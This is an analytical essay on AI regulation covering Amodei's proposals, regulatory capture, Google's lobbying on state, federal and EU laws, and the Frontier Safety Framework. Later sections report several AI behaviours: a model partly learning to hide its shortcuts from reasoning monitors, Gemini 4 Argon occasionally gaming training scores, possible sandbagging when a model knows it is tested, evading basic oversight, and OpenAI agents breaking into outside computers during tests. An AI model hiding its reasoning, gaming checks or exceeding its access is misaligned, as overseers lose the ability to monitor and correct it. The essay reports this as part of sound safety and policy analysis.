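A sceptic could cite Amodei's own changing proposals against him. In June he wanted tests in four areas. In September he added embedded evaluators, and in November a legal speed limit. By his own account, the June proposal would have been out of date before Christmas even if Congress had passed it at once. The usual remedy is a law that sets the goal and lets a regulator update the tests, but that gives more discretion to an agency that may not understand the technology, which was Hayek's original complaint.

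The harm from delay also grows over time. Amodei reports that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in American or European approval, partly because regulators assume most candidates do not work. He wants faster approval for medicines developed with AI, and says he worries more about slow regulators than about missed risks for such uses. Yet he names the regulation of drugs, cars and aircraft as a model for regulating AI itself. Advocates of lighter rules will ask why an AI regulator would not become slow and pessimistic too.

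Amodei replies that waiting has drawbacks too. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks the risks of frontier models are now clear enough to regulate. His argument is convincing for cybersecurity, where the evidence is already available, but less so for loss of control, where researchers are still working out what to measure.

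### Rules written by the companies they bind

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It does not require bribery. A rule on AI testing might cost or save a handful of companies billions of dollars but make only a small difference to any one voter, so the companies send lawyers to all the consultations that voters skip. The regulator also needs to understand the technology, which the companies know best. It hires people from the industry, many of whom expect to go back. After some years its officials see most problems the way the companies do, without realizing that they have been captured.

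Capture can produce rules that are too weak, which protect companies from the public, or too heavy, which protect large companies from small ones. For example, a mandatory test with a hypothetical price of $10 million would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $50 million 20%.

Libertarians suspect Amodei of wanting heavy regulation. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) was subtitled "Conveniently, It's the Kind Anthropic Can Afford." When he published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more accusations that he was trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Amodei mentions the charge himself.

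The evidence is mixed on whether Amodei's proposals are self-interested. A threshold set by computing power would exempt most start-ups. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with a federal law to shield a company from lawsuits. A company designing rules purely for its own comfort would have asked for the opposite on both points. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an agreement that everyone slows down together would greatly benefit a company already in front. Self-interest does not make him wrong. Bengio wants stricter controls than Amodei does, and he has no frontier product to defend, since he runs a non-profit with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

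An industry-funded tester like the one Hassabis proposes is more vulnerable to the weak kind of capture because it would depend on few contributors. In the voluntary phase, a company that disliked its result could leave, so the tester would have the most reason to be lenient while setting its first standards. If the tester's board then decided when a pass should become compulsory, members who preferred the voluntary arrangement could delay the change by repeatedly saying that the tests needed more work.

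The companies also control most of the information. They publish long reports on the risks of their models, but they decide what goes into them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." An outside tester who sees only what the company provides has much the same problem, even if someone else pays for the testing.

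Supporters of an industry-funded body reply that government cannot hire enough of the right people on civil service pay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related point about OpenAI's plan, which would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. It finds that the duties in the plan form a sequence, and that some of them, such as severe-risk evaluations, depend on earlier steps that the plan does not spell out. Congress could therefore order a test that nobody is able to run.

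The staffing problem is real, but it is a reason to pay staff well, and a compulsory levy like the one Thomas suggests could cover the cost. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers that the government licenses and inspects. Licensed testers could pay market salaries, but they would also compete for customers. A developer free to choose would be tempted to pick the most lenient tester, so the government would do better to assign one itself.

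A public examiner, though, is vulnerable to political pressure. Amodei writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. His company, Anthropic, has some experience of government control, since the US froze its models overnight in June.

### Where the camps part

Amodei wants the government to have the power now to block the release of models that fail testing. Hassabis would wait until the tests had proved reliable, while Google's plan starts with voluntary audits. The decision should depend on how well the tests predict trouble. Suppose 40 frontier models are tested in a year and two of them are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would, on average, stop nearly four safe models and nearly two dangerous ones. Many people would accept that if the safe models were delayed by a month, but far fewer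 would if the delay were a year. Testers could start collecting evidence today by recording a verdict on each model before release and later comparing it with what the model did.

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the tester would come from giving the same model to two testers, one paid by developers and one publicly funded, with neither seeing the other's result. If they reached similar verdicts over several years, the fear of industry capture would look exaggerated. If the developer-funded tester was consistently more lenient, especially towards its largest contributors, adding independent board members would not make up for that bias, however many there were.

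**Whether states may legislate.** Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would allow some preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. Companies understandably worry about having to follow many different sets of rules. According to Fortune, all 50 states introduced AI bills in one year, and 38 adopted transparency and safety measures. But two laws with incompatible requirements would be a greater obstacle than 38 that require roughly the same safety report. Evidence of actual conflicts between state laws, or of products that companies withheld because of them, would strengthen the case for preemption. A danger that a state caught after federal officials missed it would be strong evidence against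 it.

**Whether development should slow before the rules exist.** In his introduction to an analysis by Tim Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the economist Noah Smith says the biggest question in the debate about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake. Clark and a colleague wanted the world at least to have the option of slowing down. Whether to slow down depends on what researchers would do with the time, the test Amodei applied to the 2023 letter. Anthropic could help answer that question by publishing what its staff found and fixed during its own training delay. The case for slowing down now would be much stronger if a few extra weeks exposed serious faults that the normal schedule would have missed,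 and weaker if they exposed little or if developers outside the agreement used the time to catch up.

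## How Google has acted on actual AI laws

Google's slogan doesn't commit it to anything until a legislator writes a bill. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have written several, and the company has had to take positions on specific duties and penalties. It opposed the first serious American bill, then asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Later it signed the European Union's code of practice, with complaints, and it now says it has supported state laws much like the ones it wanted overridden.

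### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have been the first American law on the safety of frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and set up a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. It would also have required an outside audit every year and let the state attorney general sue developers for violations.

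Google opposed the bill in its own name. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes the company's letter to lawmakers, in which it claimed that the bill would make "California one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The article appeared on 14 August, and the legislature softened the bill later that month, so Google was objecting to a stricter text than the one that reached Governor Gavin Newsom.

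Trade associations kept opposing the softened version. NetChoice (2024), which counted Google among its members, acknowledged the amendments in a joint letter but objected that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signatories asked for a veto in September, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees", liability "regardless of culpability" and compulsory kill switches. They also agreed that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were "critical", so they made the same two points as Google's two-part sentence. Letters like these are weaker evidence of Google's position than its own letter. Google's dues help to pay for them, but an association writes for many members and may be blunter than some of them would be.

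NetChoice's objection has not aged well, since Google itself now proposes checks on developers before they release a frontier model.

Still, the bill also had opponents with no product to sell, including Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how anyone used them. Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

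In June 2024, while the bill was moving through the legislature, Walker offered an alternative by pairing his seven principles for regulation with support for five bills in Congress. That fits a sincere preference for national rules, but it was also convenient for Google, because California was much closer to passing a law than Congress was.

### What Google asked the Trump administration for

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted on 13 March 2025 for the administration's AI Action Plan, Google wrote that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation would do. It asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, a subject it called "properly a federal prerogative". Google repeated the request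 in its public summary, where it warned of "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development".

No state had yet enacted a law on frontier safety. California's legislature had passed a bill, but Newsom had vetoed it. Google was asking for protection from a patchwork of state laws that it expected to develop.

Google instead asked Washington for mostly voluntary measures. The Commerce Department would create "voluntary technical evaluations" for major risks, develop guidelines and help a private testing industry grow. Google did want the government to be able to assess frontier models itself in areas where officials have special knowledge, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers would cooperate with their home government on narrow tests, and other countries would accept the results, which Google called "test once, run everywhere". It also said governments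 should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. Google's plan would have taken away the states' power to bind frontier developers without specifying a binding federal rule to replace it.

Google also wanted to limit liability. It argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, so developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". That is reasonable if a bank uses a general model in its loan department against the developer's advice. It does not help when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers during the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because no customer misused the model.

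Manyika was gentler that month in Google's *Creating Digital Pathways for All* (2025), a conversation with the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga. He called for "enabling policy" that addressed risks while leaving room for innovation, and listed compute, data, electricity and skills among the things developing countries lacked. He did not mention preemption or liability. Banga, citing a friend, gave a harsher version of Google's slogan, saying that failing to regulate AI would be a big error but regulating it badly would be "an even bigger error".

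### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model belongs in this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

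Thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice on how to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CADE Project's *Google to sign EU’s AI Code of Practice despite concerns*. Signing is optional, but companies covered by the Act must meet its duties even if they don't sign. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory should adopt a risk framework, report to the Commission on each covered model and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

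Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the EU's AI code of practice, three days before the duties took effect. According to Euronews (2025), Walker considered the final code better than earlier drafts but feared that the Act and the code could slow Europe down. He objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Emirates 24/7's *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* also quoted his hope that the code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools".

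Google could have refused to sign, as Meta did. But signing gives a company a clearer way to show that it complies with a law it has to obey anyway, so the signature is better evidence that Google will work under binding rules than that it wanted them. Four months earlier, Google had asked the US government to "combat restrictive foreign AI barriers" and criticised the disclosure rules under discussion in the EU. Google may have seen no contradiction in lobbying against a rule and then following it.

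The Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so its maximum fine on that basis would be more than $10 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

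### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to design a better approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 with their work in mind (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Wiener dropped the mandatory shutdown switch, the annual audit and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 90 seconds of Alphabet's revenue.

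Google was already doing much of this. Senator Wiener's office said the bill would turn the voluntary commitments of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and create "a level playing field". The main change for Google is that it can no longer quietly abandon its framework. This matters more than the size of the fine because a prosecutor can now ask whether the company followed the framework it published.

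In its June 2026 white paper, Google writes that "we have supported U.S. state legislation" requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 fits that description, but Google does not name the laws or say when it supported them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, when an endorsement could still affect the outcome. Google published its white paper almost six months after the law took effect.

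The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, responded to SB 53 by saying Congress should now "advance a unified, national framework", according to *The AI midterms have already begun* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. In December, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn it into a version of SB 53, under a headline that said she "guts" it. The version she and the legislature agreed on dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.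 The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Google's general statement about state legislation could also cover the RAISE Act, but it doesn't show whether the company preferred the original bill or Hochul's version. The two state laws are also a poor example of a patchwork, because a developer that publishes one good framework and reports incidents within 72 hours would satisfy most of both.

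### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws through a budget bill. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, without putting any federal safety rule in their place. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, and abandoned it less than 24 hours later. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In its March submission, Google had asked for the principle but had not proposed a ten-year ban or one covering every kind of AI law.

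A second attempt in Congress failed later that year, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation. AllMind, an investors' news feed, says the campaign that followed combined Justice Department lawsuits, Commerce Department reviews and pressure on Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It counts 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which only 145 became law. Many state AI laws deal with matters such as deepfakes, which have little to do with how Google develops a frontier model.

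The approach changed in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that paired preemption of state laws with federal duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states would have lost the power to pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was more favorable but doubted the bill's chances.

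Three years is a sensible length for a trade like this, because if the federal duties turned out to be weak, states could legislate again without needing Congress to pass a repeal. However, a developer might expect to spend those three years lobbying for an extension.

The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among its original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists duties that increase with the developer's size: model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

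Google's white paper, published a month earlier, has many of the same parts as the bill. The main difference is that the bill would require audits by law, whereas Walker calls them voluntary. Google has softened its language on preemption. It now says it has "supported initiatives in various states" but that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. Google doesn't say whether a lead jurisdiction would set a minimum that states could add to or bar states from making their own rules, and most of the argument over preemption is about that choice.

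### Rules Google says it wants

Google does ask Congress for some binding rules. In the white paper, it says federal law should require a chatbot to remind children that it is not a person, avoid encouraging emotional dependence and send users who mention self-harm to crisis services. The law should also ban game-like rewards designed to keep children using a chatbot. Google has signed a pledge that data-centre operators will not pass their energy costs on to other customers, and it wants Congress to make that pledge law. It also wants Congress to require watermarks for AI-generated content, and gives its own system, SynthID, as an example.

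These are real duties, and a company that opposed all regulation would not propose them. Some would also burden Google less than its rivals. For example, a competitor without a watermark would have to build one or adopt somebody else's, perhaps Google's. Google is more defensive where a rule could be very expensive. The white paper argues that training on public web data should remain "fair use", meaning Google would not have to pay for it.

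Other endorsements require little of Google. PPC Land's *Google backs 14 bipartisan bills to shield US workers* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google backed 14 federal bills on preparing workers for AI. Training programmes and better labour statistics may be good policy, but they do not restrict what Google can release.

*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) makes the broader objection stated in its title, and the objection has some merit. The frontier capabilities that Google wants a regulator to measure are help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list omits loss of control, although Manyika had named it at Chatham House as a reason to start work early, and Hassabis's standards body would test for signs of it.

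### Lobbying and political money

Lobbying filings are limited evidence of Google's position on AI laws, because American companies must report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. Transformer reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia spent $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Meta spent $5.8 million, the most of any technology company, so Google spent less than that, and its spending also covered lobbying on antitrust, privacy and the rest of its business.

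Political donations are also hard to connect to a position on AI law. Google gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund in January 2025, and the White House later named it among the donors to its new ballroom, but companies make such gifts to gain access to officials on many subjects. The best-known industry campaign group, Leading the Future, got its launch money mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so its attacks on candidates who favour AI rules are not evidence of Google's position.

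### Sincere support or cheap talk

The suspicion that Google supports regulation only in words is older than any of these laws. In December 2022, Manyika told a conference that "many of us embrace regulation". Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, responded that Google and other software giants had opposed legislation that would limit their launches or open their algorithms to inspection. Curry named no bill, so Google had little to rebut, but there is now a record of how it has acted on specific laws.

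A company can want regulation and still oppose a badly drafted bill. Google's defenders can point out that Newsom and Lofgren also rejected SB 1047, that Google signed the European code when Meta would not, and that it has asked Congress to impose duties it would have to follow itself. They can also say that the white paper's tone changed because models had become more dangerous, and that Amodei changed his mind for similar reasons.

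The March 2025 submission is the strongest evidence against them. In it, Google asked the federal government to keep all states from regulating frontier AI safety, including any that might draft a good law, and offered voluntary evaluations in return. Google faced no badly drafted state law at the time. It publicly supported state legislation once there were laws that mostly required what it already did. The two duties most likely to cost Google money or delay a product are liability and compulsory testing before release. It has resisted liability and has accepted compulsory testing only as something that "could" come later.

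Judging by this record, Google prefers rules that are national, flexible and close to its current practice, and it will follow other rules if it has to. This position is more than public relations, but it is much weaker than the support for regulation that most people would infer from Manyika's headline. Many well-run companies in other industries view their regulators the same way, though few of them say their product might endanger humanity.

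### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and predicts hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, and perhaps about their donations to the ballroom. It advises clients to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Google has more statements to reconcile than most companies, including a slogan, a safety framework and a 2025 submission.

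*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, reports that in October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, now hopes to chair the House Science Committee and wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", an aim consistent with Google's position.

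Other Democrats want more. Trahan plans one bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and another clarifying when companies are liable for harm their systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police developers. On 1 December, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails and that the party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

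How much of this becomes law depends on Trump. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass within months. It would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and have narrower preemption. He thinks Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump, companies will soften their opposition, and Trump might then sign. Claims Journal, however, reports "steep odds" because Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules.

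The vote counts support what Hashim says about passing a bill, but not about overriding a veto. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over only four or five Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 or 12 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted in favour. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, suggests two ways round this: a crisis could change Republican minds, or Congress could attach AI rules to one of the bills it has to pass every year. He told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate".

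Hashim wrote the morning after the election, and his forecast may be too optimistic because it depends on Trump signing something he has so far opposed. A compromise like the FRONTIER Act seems more likely in 2027 than mandatory approval of new models. Google could probably accept that compromise. Trahan's liability bill would be harder for Google to accept, because the bill may make developers liable for harm that Google told the administration in 2025 was the responsibility of others.

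## Whether AI capability is outrunning risk management

Manyika's principle that capability should not outrun risk management implies a limit on how fast capability should grow. To follow it, a developer would need to measure what its models can do and how well its safeguards work, and have a rule for what to do when capability gets ahead.

Researchers can measure capability by giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. Safeguards are harder to measure, and the two have no common unit. If a model solves 80 per cent of a set of hacking problems, there is no equivalent percentage for a company's defences to compare with that score. A developer therefore has to consider each harmful task separately and ask whether the model can now do it and whether the protections against it already work. A company that started its safety work late can still fail this test, even if that work is improving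 quickly.

Twelve days before the article about Manyika appeared, Kareem Ayoub, Google DeepMind's vice president of AI technical strategy, told a conference in Amsterdam that the safety debate comes down to a tension between exponential capability and linear governance (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Ayoub says companies can fence AI in, like banks did*). Taken literally, this means capability will outrun governance, because exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth. Ayoub proposed copying the banks of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which put trading algorithms inside fixed rules that the banks could check. A cap on the size of a trade works however clever the algorithm is. The comparison is weaker for a model that is good at breaking into computers, because the system that enforces its limits is also a computer system.

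Ayoub named Google's Frontier Safety Framework as part of the answer.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The framework is Google DeepMind's policy for detecting and handling severe risks from its models. With the first version, in May 2024, DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt such a policy, according to a Substack review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. DeepMind published the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), on 17 April.

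Google works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, then identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. These define a critical capability level, the threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google added safeguards. Google has set five of these levels in four risk domains.

| Risk domain | What a model at the critical level can do, or has done | Security level |
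|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
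| AI research and misalignment: acceleration | Speed up AI development so that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research and misalignment: automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels, which Google adapted from the research institute RAND, describe how well a developer protects a model's weights from theft. Level 2+ covers theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and make the data centre more secure.

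In April, Google added two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One concerns weapons and the other concerns stealth. A model reaches the stealth level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

None of these thresholds contains a number, so someone has to decide what counts as a severe scale or a substantial acceleration, often with little evidence. In its safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because there was so little historical data. Without numbers, two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, but inventing numbers would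 not help.

**Testing.** Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for a small release to trusted testers. Its staff run early-warning evaluations, which are tests built around specific threats. They give the model tools and extra computing power so that they don't underestimate what an attacker could do with it. For each critical level, they also set a slightly lower alert threshold, which should warn them before a model crosses the critical level. Later versions of a model get a full assessment only if they are substantially more capable.

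Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, says that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and that both had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

After an alert, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may just change the alert threshold. That is sensible when the alert came too early, but a company in a hurry would also do it to get past an inconvenient alert, so Google should publish its reasons whenever it changes a threshold.

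For a model that reaches a critical level, Google's safeguards can include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, verifying users and closing accounts. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. Google writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It releases the model only once the responsible people inside the company have accepted the safety case.

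In judging that risk, Google may consider what its rivals have done. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This holds for any single release, since a criminal who can already use a rival's model gains little from Google's. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google can also call its protection of a model's weights adequate because it matches what others do for comparable models. If capabilities outpaced safeguards across the industry, each company could still meet its own standard by comparing itself with the rest.

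Google assigns the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". The framework's governance section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews. The Substack review welcomes the new thresholds and the stronger security level, but calls this section thin and objects that the framework relies on Google's internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page describes a council that evaluates the company's research and projects, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King. The framework does not mention that council.

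If a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google would "aim to share" relevant information with the authorities. That is a weaker promise than the outside pre-release testing Hassabis has proposed.

### Whether Google has promised to stop

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists Google DeepMind among eight developers whose policies include conditions for halting development plans. This listing may reflect an earlier version of Google's framework, because version 3.1 only weakly supports it.

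Google sets out when a model above a critical level is acceptable for "further development or deployment". For the misuse domains, it requires adequate safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that speed up AI research, it also requires them for high-risk uses inside Google, but not for further development. The only condition on further development is therefore the security of the weights. Google can meet it by reaching the recommended security level, or by deciding either that its existing security is adequate or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

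A model that failed even this condition would presumably have to wait until security improved. But the framework contains no promise to stop training it, and does not specify who would order a stop or what would have to change before work resumed.

In effect, the framework controls releases. Google could follow it fully while training a model far more dangerous than any it knew how to release safely, as long as it judged the weights to be secure. Manyika referred to "capability development", so if he meant it literally, he was asking for more than his company's policy requires. California law now requires Google to follow its published framework, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that Google had broken a promise to reduce risk to a level that Google itself considers acceptable.

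In one respect, the framework covers more than Hassabis's test just before release. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, including automating AI research, once a model crosses one of the thresholds for AI research or stealth.

### AI research as a worked example

Gemini 4 Argon is an example of how Google applies one of the domains. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October 2026, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in the post *Gemini 4 Argon*. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) is more than 90 pages long.

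In the AI research domain, the danger is the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei, with new models arriving faster than anyone can test them. Someone who stole a model capable of this could also use it to build more powerful ones. Google measures this risk differently from the others because it does not expect any outsider to work much harder than it does at automating AI research, so it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence. Tests for weapons have to allow for the possibility that a terrorist group might put more effort into getting a model's help than Google's testers do.

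Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research with Argon, though it says some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. If that is right, Argon is below the critical level for acceleration and does not yet require the stricter security that goes with that level.

The words "end-to-end" matter because speeding up one step shortens the whole project by a smaller proportion. Suppose that writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day research project and AI makes it four times faster. The coding now takes 10 days, but the project still takes 70. An engineer could truthfully say that AI had revolutionized their work even if the company's overall progress had changed much less.

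A model reaches this threshold only after progress has sped up. This is a weakness, though Google's alert thresholds should provide some warning. Anthropic's comparable threshold also applies when the company expects such an acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

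In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research.

Google and METR could both be right. They studied different companies, and a model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while much of the research around it still moves at human speed. But METR also found that Anthropic's risk report, published in August, had understated the acceleration. Google's finding of no significant acceleration is also a self-assessment, and it would be more convincing if METR or a similar group had examined Google's internal data and agreed.

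Outside assessment also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. So readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot see.

If AI progress doubled in speed across the industry, safety procedures on a fixed schedule would offer less protection. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, but each year would bring as much progress as two did before. An alert threshold that once gave six months' warning would give about three. The framework allows Google to respond by testing more often or moving its alert thresholds, but does not require it to.

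### How Argon behaved, and a training mistake

The same domain covers misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The results here are fairly encouraging. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, it tried to get a high score without doing the task properly.

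Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Google's report has a section on this problem in its assessment of weapons risks, where a model that deliberately did badly could appear safer than it was.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Dragan and Popa also describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. The model partly learned to stop mentioning them. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

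This matters for the framework because Google names monitoring of a model's reasoning as a safeguard it could add if internal use became too risky. The accident shows that ordinary training can damage that safeguard while the usual metrics improve. A company that had counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a success. Google caught the mistake, published it and cited it as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning, so this is also an example of risk management working.

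### The responsibility team's move

Between Argon's development and its release, Google reorganised some of the people who assess such risks. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. The team's work includes assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Gemini models, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a pseudonymous article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

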